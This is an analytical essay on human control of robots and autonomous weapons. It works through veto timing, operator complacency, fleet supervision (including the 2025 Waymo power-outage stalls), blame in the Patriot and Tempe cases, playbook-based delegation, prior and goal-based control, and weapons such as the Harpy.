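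Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second and the procession appears on the video 120 metres ahead, so the operator has 12 seconds. The operator is glancing between the video and a map, and takes 3 seconds to notice the people, 3 to see that they are mourners and 2 to decide. The link delay is 0.3 seconds in total, and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away. The total is 10.3 seconds, leaving 1.7 to spare. If the operator is also watching a second drone and takes 6 seconds to notice the people, the total is 13.3 seconds and the veto comes too late.

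These numbers are invented, but they show where a designer could look for improvements. A perfect link would save only 0.3 seconds, while flying at half the speed would give the operator another 12. The designer should also use the times of a slow operator on a bad day, because if the average operator only just manages to stop the drone, roughly half of all vetoes will come too late.

When a robot must wait for approval, its supervisor has no deadline as long as waiting does no harm. A drone can hover over an empty field until its battery runs low. But a car that stops in a junction blocks everyone behind it, and an air-defence crew that waits too long may be hit by the missile. So the choice between requiring approval and allowing a veto depends on whether it is worse for the robot to act wrongly or to do nothing.

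### Losing track of what the robot is doing

The time a supervisor takes to notice a problem varies more than the other times, and it tends to grow during a quiet watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. A more reliable robot makes noticing harder in one respect, because the supervisor sees fewer problems and has less reason to expect one.

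A person who only monitors a robot also loses situation awareness. Steering requires constant prediction of what will happen next, but a person who is just watching can stop predicting and then has to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Wilson and colleagues point out that the loop in this older research mainly concerned information. On that reading, a supervisor can be out of the loop even with a working stop button.

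Drivers' situation awareness under automation depends on what they do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews experiments on cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front and on systems that do most of the driving. Under both, drivers who took up other tasks had worse situation awareness than when driving manually, and the highly automated car gave them more opportunity to take up such tasks. It is less clear that supervision is restful. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies find an unsuitable level of mental workload under partial automation, while others find about the same level as in manual driving.

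Supervisors may stay more alert if the task requires them to act. In an experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and both automated conditions produced less tracking error than manual work. This is a good argument for requiring approval rather than passive monitoring, at least for keeping people alert. However, faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that pilots made better decisions about targets.

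Approval is a weaker safeguard when the machine is usually right, because people come to rely on it. If 999 of a drone's 1,000 proposed actions are fine, an operator who checks each one carefully will almost always find nothing wrong, and will probably start to approve them by habit. The operator may then miss a danger because the machine gave no warning, or follow bad advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

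Adding a human can make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI systems together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but when the AI was not better, combining them improved performance. The losses probably occur because people who are worse at the task than the machine cannot tell which of its answers to correct. The evidence covers decision systems in general and doesn't settle who should decide to fire a weapon, because a person may be needed to answer for that decision even if they do not improve it.

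### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes as machines take over more of a task. The paper defines the degree of automation as higher when a machine supports a later stage, such as choosing actions instead of analysing information, or works at a higher level within a stage. It compared routine performance, performance after the automation failed, workload and situation awareness.

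More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people worse at dealing with failures. Wickens sums up this result in *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*: "the higher the tree, the harder it falls." The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. This applies to supervision, where the robot chooses what to do and the human checks it.

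Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this applies outside the laboratory. They studied qualified nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulations and found only weak evidence of the trade-off. In a further exchange, they questioned whether anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from experiments like those 18. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

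Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation) that the nuclear study could not have settled the matter. They criticised its low statistical power, its measures and the type of automation it examined, and thought it gave too little weight to what the expert operators reported. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

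Wickens's side seems right that a study with low statistical power cannot show that an effect is absent. But Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to ask for evidence from experts, because a drone crew with years of training may cope with a failure that a volunteer in a short experiment could not. Later writers have mostly accepted the trade-off. Johnson (2025), for example, presents it as a clear finding of earlier research. Lecture slides hosted by NASA add that a transparent system, which shows people what it is doing, can reduce the harm. For robots in morally sensitive work, it would be prudent to assume that the trade-off is real until somebody tests it on the people who will do the job.

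### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control at an acceptable standard. A common estimate is:

fan-out = 1 + (time a robot can be left alone / time each intervention takes)

If each robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 1 + 9/1 = 10. While one robot works alone, the supervisor has time to help nine others.

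This works perfectly only if the robots need help one after another. If all ten need it at once, the supervisor helps the first immediately and the last waits 9 minutes. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 2 minutes, even though the supervisor is idle for about a sixth of the time. Switching between robots also takes time. If the supervisor needs half a minute to work out what each robot is doing before helping it, the fan-out falls to 1 + 9/1.5 = 7.

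Time in the queue also uses up the time available for a veto, because nobody is looking at the problem yet. The number of robots a person can keep working, called fan-out, may therefore be much larger than the number that person can stop in time. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanlike robots, cites work by Wong and Seet showing that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce situation awareness. It also describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs the supervisor's attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This is a sensible way to order a queue, but the method assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delays.

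In field trials with swarms, one person has directed many more robots. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA ended a swarm programme with exercises at an army training site, where a single commander directed around 100 ground and air robots. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload and found that it often crossed the threshold for overload, although the commander completed the missions. The commander could give one order to a whole group, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how many decisions the commander made. The site also had no residents, and in an inhabited town a commander directing 100 robots might not notice that one of them was frightening a family.

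Robotaxis (driverless taxis) provide a commercial test with real passengers. In February 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request took one minute, the fan-out formula would require a car to go 42 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars do. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven American companies how often humans help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

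Unlike the swarm commander, who starts the mission and directs the group, the assistants mostly wait for separate cars to send questions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its assistants give advice but do not steer, and that only a special response team in the United States could move a stopped car. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. A human who answers questions has less direct control than one who drives, but can still do harm. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

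### When hundreds of cars needed help together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they also sent a burst of these requests. The assistants fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

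City officials later used Waymo's own data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports. The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), records that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called its hotline 31 times and that one member of staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

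A fleet that runs well on an ordinary day can get into this state when many cars need help at the same time. If 800 cars asked for help at once, and all 70 assistants did nothing but answer them at one minute each, the last cars would wait 11 minutes. The requests were actually spread over some hours, but the assistants were also helping cars in other cities, and a car that got past one dark junction soon reached another. The fan-out formula treats each robot's problems as separate, so it doesn't account for a power cut that affects every car at once.

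Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before another could move, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. He also says the cars may have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

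Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo has instead begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also promised better emergency procedures, but at the city's hearing in March its representatives would not say when Waymo would have more capacity to respond.

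Waymo's change shortens the queue by sending fewer questions to humans. This may well be safe for traffic lights, because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions. It would be a poor general solution, because in the next emergency the software may need human advice. Waymo's representative also told the hearing that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it covers only crashes, not harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

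More than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Citing the city's traffic police, Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, reports that all of them belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go service. Some passengers stayed in their cars for up to 90 minutes because the doors would not open or they were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The cause was unclear and may not have been a shortage of remote help, but the incident again shows that machines with the same software and operator can fail at the same time.

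Cases that no one prepared for also arise on ordinary days. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo has since grown to more than 4,000 cars. Cummings estimates that each stoppage takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Police in Austin also described robotaxis that failed to recognise funeral processions. The car's software can request advice about a procession only if it recognises that the situation calls for it.

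### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human supervisor absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Applying the term to a particular case requires evidence that the system's design gave the supervisor no realistic chance to prevent the harm, and that people hold the supervisor responsible anyway.

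The claim about blame has some experimental support. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics professor David Abbink describes simulation studies of automated driving in which people said the driver was responsible even when they knew the driver could not reasonably be held responsible. The same interview describes Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in 2019 after a truck pulled out in front of his Tesla. He had switched on Autopilot only ten seconds earlier, so a long and boring watch can't explain his death, though he may have relied on the system too soon.

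#### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile flying straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friends. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them more about recognising threats than about spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

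A minute is a long time by the standard of the veto inequality, and a person made the final decision to fire, but the crew had no good way to find out that the machine was wrong. False alarms are a serious problem when most aircraft are friendly. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and the system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Then four of every five alarms are false, even though the system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights. A crew who know only that the system is very accurate will trust almost any alarm.

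The Tornado case therefore fits the claim about design fairly well. It fits the claim about blame less well because the inquiry listed causes beyond the crew's actions, including the system's classification criteria, the rules for opening fire, the training and the failed identification equipment.

#### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, while a safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by a second because Uber's engineers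 wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

A driver who waited for that alert could not have prevented the crash. However, this driver had spent much of the trip looking down at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tempe is therefore not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, since the driver missed a real chance to intervene.

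Uber had also made that failure more likely. The board criticised it for weak oversight of its drivers and for lacking adequate measures against the complacency that comes from watching an automated system. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. In the autumn before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

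Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, so the criminal courts dealt only with the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The claim about blame therefore fits Tempe rather well, but the claim about design is only partly true. It was fair to blame the driver for watching a phone, but the phone was not the whole explanation. Uber had given the driver the job of watching a car drive correctly for hours, after removing the second person who might have noticed that the driver had stopped watching.

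## Instructing the robot's actions in advance

With prior control, the human finishes giving instructions before the task begins, so nobody has to keep a long, dull watch. The village drone would take off with a route, a list of places to avoid and perhaps a few rules about what to do if its camera picks up people, and the operator would hear nothing from it until it landed.

### Why anyone gives up contact

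Van Diggelen and colleagues give four reasons for giving up real-time control. The link to the robot may be missing or unreliable, as it often is underwater, underground or wherever an enemy jams the radio. The robot may need to stay silent because an enemy can detect its transmissions. Events may move too fast for a person. The supervisor in the earlier veto example needed 8 seconds to notice, understand and decide, and a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 14 kilometres in that time. There may also be more robots than people to control them, as in a large swarm.

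These reasons explain why an organisation can't keep a person in contact with the robot, but they don't justify sending it anyway. An army with no radio link into a tunnel could also send a soldier or leave the tunnel alone, and each choice raises its own moral problems. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept prior control only where the surroundings are predictable enough for the plan to still fit the situation while the robot carries it out.

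### Anticipatory awareness

In the engineer Mica Endsley's model, situation awareness includes projecting current events into the near future. An operator who sees mourners walking towards a bridge, for example, can predict that they will reach it in two minutes. Anticipatory awareness also covers situations that don't follow from anything visible now. An operator who plans the flight the evening before sees no mourners, so they have to consider the possibility that somebody in the village has died.

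A live operator who mistakes the procession for market traffic may notice the coffin a moment later, but a planner who forgot about funerals cannot correct the plan during the flight. However, a planner has time for things that a live operator does not, such as asking someone who knows the village, running the flight in a simulator, or having a colleague look for flaws in the plan.

Van Diggelen and colleagues require the human to be able to anticipate all the moral risks in the space of possible scenarios. Taken literally, hardly anyone could meet this standard. It also makes control depend on whether the operator's forecast turns out to be right. If two operators prepare the same flight with equal care over two similar villages, and a funeral takes place in only one of them, then one operator had meaningful control and the other may not have, although both did the same things. Whoever approves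 the flights needs a standard they can apply before take-off, such as requiring a record of which situations the operator considered and why others seemed unlikely. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know far less about anticipatory awareness than about situation awareness.

### Routes, forbidden zones and rules

The simplest instruction is a route, a series of points with a height for each. It makes the drone's movements easy to predict, but it contains nothing about people. A forbidden zone is an area on the map that the drone must not enter, and it needs a margin around whatever it protects. If the drone's estimate of its position can be wrong by 15 metres, a boundary drawn exactly along a shrine's walls will not keep it from flying over the roof.

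If-then rules let the drone respond to events that the operator knew might happen, but not when, for example "if the camera detects more than five people on the road, climb to 150 metres". The software has to be able to detect the condition. It may be able to count people, but it probably can't tell whether they are in mourning, so the operator has to use the head count as a substitute. The drone will then climb away from a football match but fly low over three mourners walking behind a coffin.

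Rules can also conflict. If another rule forbids flying above 100 metres because of helicopters, the operator has to say which rule takes priority. A set of n true-or-false conditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so ten conditions produce 1,024. Somebody has to work out which of these combinations matter, though most never will.

The instructions also need a default action for situations that no rule covers. For the village flight, returning home is probably the best default, since the worst result is a few missing photographs. But a patient could die if a drone carrying blood to a hospital turned back at every surprise.

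### Playbooks

Writing every rule from scratch is slow, so researchers borrowed an idea from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and trained players know what to do. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways a supervisor can instruct a machine. The table applies them to the village drone.

| Instruction | Example | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a photograph of every street by noon | Achieve it by any available means |
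| Plan | Fly to these points in this order | Follow it, whatever the outcome |
| Prohibition | Stay away from the shrine | Avoid that action or state |
| Stipulation | Include the north bridge | Make it part of whatever else it does |
| Policy | Privacy matters more than sharp pictures | Choose what scores best on these values |

For everything except a policy, the machine must also report if it cannot comply. A play usually combines several of these instructions. In an early prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft, the operator could choose a play called "Airfield Denial". The software already contained the usual stages of flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could then add as much detail as seemed useful, down to whether the aircraft should fly in formation. A planning program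 filled in the rest and reported any plan it found impossible, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The operator could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

Selecting a prewritten play is fast, but it moves many moral decisions from the operator to whoever wrote the play. An operator who makes five selections has probably not thought about how low the aircraft will fly over a town, because the play's author chose a default, perhaps years earlier. That default may well be better than what a hurried operator would have written, since its author had time to consult lawyers and pilots. But the operator has to know the default to foresee what the aircraft will do.

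Miller recommends policies for orders that supervisors must give long in advance, for circumstances they mostly can't anticipate. His team built a policy system for allocating communications bandwidth on a battlefield. A commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needed the information from a particular satellite for a particular unit. The software checked the commander's statements in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and used the first one that matched. Such numbers suit bandwidth well enough, but it's much harder to assign a number to disturbing a funeral. A policy also lets the machine choose its own actions, so its behavior is less predictable to the human than if it were following a set route.

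Later systems use plays for mixed groups of robots. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, which lets one operator control air, ground and sea vehicles. When the operator calls for air surveillance of a building, the software recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for controlling uncrewed naval boats. Before a mission, people decide which tasks the boats may carry out by themselves and which need human approval. They can also lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. This is a promising use of prior control because it settles in advance which decisions must be referred to a person. However, the proposed "human-approved" mode also lets an action go ahead if nobody vetoes it before a visible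 timer runs out, so it is partly a veto system. The design is still a concept, and only four naval experts assessed the team's interfaces.

### What the experiments found

Raja Parasuraman, Galster, Miller and colleagues (2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture-the-flag in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. When participants couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend, plays made missions shorter and more successful. People did better still when they could mix plays with manual control, although this slightly raised their workload. Flexible interfaces beat restricted ones when people supervised four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

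Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, recruited six pairs of young men who regularly played video games. Each pair shared a group of simulated drones. They had to attack important targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer messages, and they did this with manual control, with aids for managing the cameras, or with plays. The aids did worst overall. Plays and manual control compared as follows:

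| Measure | Manual control | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attack a target in the urban area | 65 s | 33 s |
| Accuracy in attacking targets | 56% | 60% |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 66% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 66% |

The differences in attack time, civilian marking and messages answered were statistically significant, but those in attack accuracy and overall score were not. Participants reported about the same workload in every condition. Fern and colleagues think plays may have left people with spare attention, since they marked more civilian vehicles correctly and replied faster to the messages they answered. But they also answered fewer messages, which could mean they were too absorbed in the camera pictures to notice the others.

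In both experiments people called the plays while the robots were working. In the NASA study, the play for attacking a target only pointed the drones' cameras at it and put the laser and weapon on standby, and the participant still had to fire. The results therefore support plays as a quick way of giving orders, but they are much weaker evidence about whether someone can write good orders for a robot that will be out of contact for hours. Fern and colleagues also warn that their plays helped because they fitted the tasks, and that a small set would probably suit constantly changing tasks poorly. Miller has a similar concern, and compares badly designed delegation to having a poorly trained subordinate who causes more work than he saves.

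### The Harpy, the torpedo and the mine

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the operator gives it the signature of a particular kind of radar, which is the pattern of signals that radar emits. The Harpy then searches for up to two hours without human intervention and attacks if it finds a match. They say the two-hour limit is there to help the operator's anticipatory awareness, since the operator doesn't have to predict further ahead than that. They add that the weapon is not meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

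They conclude that the operator is in control, because the operator gave detailed instructions and had an accurate idea of what the weapon would meet. But nothing in the weapon ensures that this idea is accurate. The signature identifies a radar, but not what is beside it. The enemy may have parked the radar next to a clinic, and the operator could be right about the target without knowing the clinic is there. To avoid this, the operator would need to know how the enemy positions its radars and who lives nearby.

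The guided torpedo and the acoustic naval mine from the 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues show what happens as the description of the target gets tighter or looser:

| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | The particular ship | The exact path to it |
| Harpy | The kind of radar, and a limit of two hours | Which radar of that kind, and what is near it |
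| Acoustic mine | The sound signature of a ship, and where the mine lies | Which ship with that signature, when it comes, and who is aboard |
| Unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise threats | The order itself | What counts as a threat |

The mine's owners know much less than the torpedo crew about what they will destroy. If the signature fits only one ship, they have more or less chosen that ship. But it may fit a class of forty, one of which the enemy has since converted to carry wounded sailors. The owners have then chosen only the class, and which of the forty comes by is left to chance. The matching is also never perfect. If the designers loosen it so that a target with a damaged propeller still sets off the mine, more ships of other kinds will set it off too.

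As the description loosens, the machine therefore gains discretion in two ways. More things fit the description, and eventually the machine has to interpret it, as with the unmanned vessel. The Harpy's operator has at least specified what it may attack in terms the machine can check, though one could argue that even "destroy a radar of this kind" names a goal and not an action.

### Why duration matters

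Suppose that unforeseen moral events happen at an average rate of r = 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours. An event counts if it affects people's values and the robot has no instruction for it, like the funeral. If we divide a mission of t hours into n short intervals, the chance of an event in any one of them is about rt/n. The chance that none occurs in the whole mission is then (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. So the chance of at least one event is:

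P = 1 − e^(−rt)

That gives about 2.5 percent for half an hour, 10 percent for two hours and 70 percent for a day. The rate is invented, so these figures are only an illustration. The formula holds only if the rate stays constant and one event doesn't change the chance of another. Many of the events it counts would do no harm.

Assuming a constant rate is probably too optimistic, because the information ages during the mission. If the rate starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 every hour, rt in the formula becomes 0.05t + 0.025t². The chance for half an hour is still only about 3 percent, but for two hours it is 18 percent. A time limit therefore helps more than the simple formula suggests. Proposals for legal limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate rest on similar reasoning.

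An operator who will accept a 5 percent chance can work backwards from the constant rate to a limit of about one hour. Halving the rate by preparing better would double that limit.

The number of robots matters as much as the number of hours. Twenty drones that each spend two hours over a different village fly for 40 hours in total, which at the constant rate gives an 86 percent chance that at least one of them meets something unforeseen. People give up contact partly because they have too many robots to control, so they are most tempted to rely on prior control when at least one of their forecasts is most likely to fail.

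### Is a decision made beforehand still a human decision?

The case that van Diggelen and colleagues make for prior control runs roughly like this:

1. Control is meaningful if informed people make the moral decisions and can answer for them.
2. A machine can carry out a decision long after a person has made it.
3. If the instruction is precise enough, the robot has no moral decision left to make.
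4. The person who gave the instruction correctly foresaw the situations that the robot would meet.
5. So that person had meaningful control, even without any contact during the task.

People can make decisions in advance. A householder who ties the trigger of a shotgun to the front door has decided to shoot whoever comes in. But the householder has made the same decision about a burglar, a firefighter and a daughter coming home early, and was probably thinking only of the burglar. So we learn little from calling a decision human. The argument depends on how precise the instruction is and how accurate the forecast is, and these are connected, because nobody can write a precise instruction for a situation they haven't thought of.

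One objection is that some judgements can't be made without knowing the particular case. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, move in and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The laws of war require them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, but those principles offer little guidance here, and an order given the day before would hardly offer more.

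A defender of prior control can reply that it isn't meant for apartment buildings, and that a rule can be made cautious, for example by allowing attacks only on radars in open ground. This is a good reply where circumstances hardly vary, as with a warship far from any shipping lane. Elsewhere it works only if the robot can reliably tell whether a radar is in open ground, and the cautious rule will also forbid some attacks that a person on the spot would have been right to make.

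Another objection is that forecasts fail. The usual reply, which is fair, is that people also fail in real time, as the Uruzgan crew did when they misjudged a convoy despite having live pictures of it. But somebody could still have stopped that strike at the last minute, whereas nobody can correct a bad instruction until the robot lands. If a hundred robots have the same instruction, they can all make the same mistake. Miller's scheme has a partial safeguard, since the machine has to report when it can't comply, but a set-and-forget robot has nobody to report to. The designer can program it to return when it meets something unexpected, but this requires software that can recognise the unexpected. Short missions and cautious defaults considerably reduce the problem but don't remove it.

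The third objection is that the operator cannot act on a change of mind. Suppose both sides agree to a ceasefire an hour after a Harpy takes off. The operator no longer wants the attack, but the Harpy can still strike for another hour and the operator cannot stop it. Defenders point out that nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell either, and we still say that the person who fired it was in control. This reply gets weaker the longer the weapon stays active. A shell lands within a minute or two, while a mine may still be active long after the war is over. The Harpy's two hours fall in between, and are probably acceptable if the operator has good reason to think nothing important will change in that time.

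In many cases the designers could also avoid the problem by giving the robot a way to receive a recall signal. A drone that must not transmit can still receive signals, and one broadcast can recall a hundred robots. Even a defence system that reacts too fast for human approval may wait hours for an attack, and a person could switch it off during that time. The signal adds a risk, because an enemy might forge or jam it, but recall is impossible only when there is no communication link, and an organisation that leaves it out for any other reason should have to explain why.

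## Giving the robot a goal

An operator who can't foresee conditions in the village can't write good rules for the drone. The operator can instead give it a goal, such as a clear photograph of every street by noon, and let it work out the flight. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose goal-based control for surroundings too unpredictable for a fixed plan, and for tasks where writing out every action would take too long. The operator writes less, but now has to foresee both what the drone will encounter and how it will respond.

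### How a robot turns a goal into actions

A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to the goal. It needs a description of the situation, a list of possible actions and their effects, and a test for whether the robot has reached the goal. It usually also needs a way to rank plans, so it can choose when several would work.

Suppose the drone has one street left to photograph. The direct route takes 4 minutes and passes low over 10 houses, while a detour takes 6 minutes and passes over none. The planner might compare them like this:

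cost = minutes + w × houses overflown

Here w is the number of minutes worth spending to leave one house undisturbed. The direct route scores 4 + 10w and the detour scores 6. The drone picks the lower score, so it takes the detour only if w is more than 0.2. The person who chose w was probably a programmer who had never heard of the village. If the programmer didn't think of houses, w is zero and the drone always takes the direct route over them.

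Now suppose that w is 0.15. The direct route costs 5.5, so the drone flies over the houses. If a headwind adds a minute to the direct route, its cost rises to 6.5 and the drone takes the detour. An operator who watched that flight might wrongly conclude that the drone avoids houses, when it will fly over them again on the next calm day.

Many robots also replan during the task, for example when something blocks the way, so a robot may carry out a different plan from the one its operator approved.

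### System understanding

The operator in this example can't predict how the drone will pursue its goal, and so lacks system understanding. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't think system understanding requires expertise in AI. The operator should know that the drone weighs houses against minutes, and roughly how many minutes a house is worth, but doesn't need to know the formula.

Their easy case is satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination and the system chooses the roads. The driver knows that roads lead there (anticipatory awareness) and that the system follows basic traffic rules (system understanding), so the system is unlikely to surprise the driver much.

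This case is easy partly because the driver is still at the wheel. The system shows the route before the journey starts, and the driver can ignore an instruction to turn down a flooded lane. A passenger who gives the same destination to a driverless car has to know whether the car can recognise a flood. Even ordinary satellite navigation can have effects that nobody chose. If it minimises only travel time, it may send hundreds of drivers past a primary school, though each of them just asked for the quickest way home.

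Van Diggelen and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how to assess system understanding and design interfaces that support it. One way to test understanding would be to show operators simulated situations, ask what the robot will do in each, and compare their answers with what it does. The situations should include close calls, like the drone on a windy day, because almost anyone can predict the easy ones.

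### A drone that looks for a face

Van Diggelen and colleagues use *Slaughterbots*, a fictional 2017 video made to warn people about autonomous weapons, as a hard case. In it, swarms of cheap, tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill political opponents whose photographs someone has uploaded. The operator would need to know whether a drone attacks a target standing among bystanders, how it treats people who look alike, and what it does when it can't see a face clearly. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator is unlikely to know all this, and conclude that the weapon can't be controlled well enough and is unethical.

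Van Diggelen and colleagues also reject the defence that the operator could trust the manufacturer and the certification agency to have built the drone properly, because both are far from the killing and know nothing of its circumstances. We do rely on manufacturers for a car's brakes, but how well brakes work doesn't depend on who is in the road. If a drone's operator relies on the manufacturer and the agency, none of the three has made the moral decision.

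### Is the radar an action and the face a goal?

Van Diggelen and colleagues class the Harpy, which searches for a radar signal, under action-level instruction. They class the fictional drone under goals because a facial image defines the target more loosely than a radar signal does. However, the two instructions have the same form. Under both, the machine searches, compares what it finds with a stored pattern, and attacks if they match. Neither operator chooses the moment of the attack or the path to the target.

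Part of the difference is that radars are easier to recognize reliably than people. Few other things transmit the same signal as a radar, but a person's face looks different as they turn their head or grow older, and relatives can look alike. A city also has many faces to scan, so even a low error rate can produce a false match. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000 and the swarm scans 50,000 people. We would expect 0.5 false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent, even if the real target has left the city.

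Even a drone that always identified the right person could still encounter its target carrying a child. The Harpy's users avoid that problem mainly by keeping the weapon away from cities. An operator who sent the face-seeking drone after one man alone in a desert would have about as little to predict as the Harpy's operator does. The surroundings therefore matter at least as much as the wording of the order.

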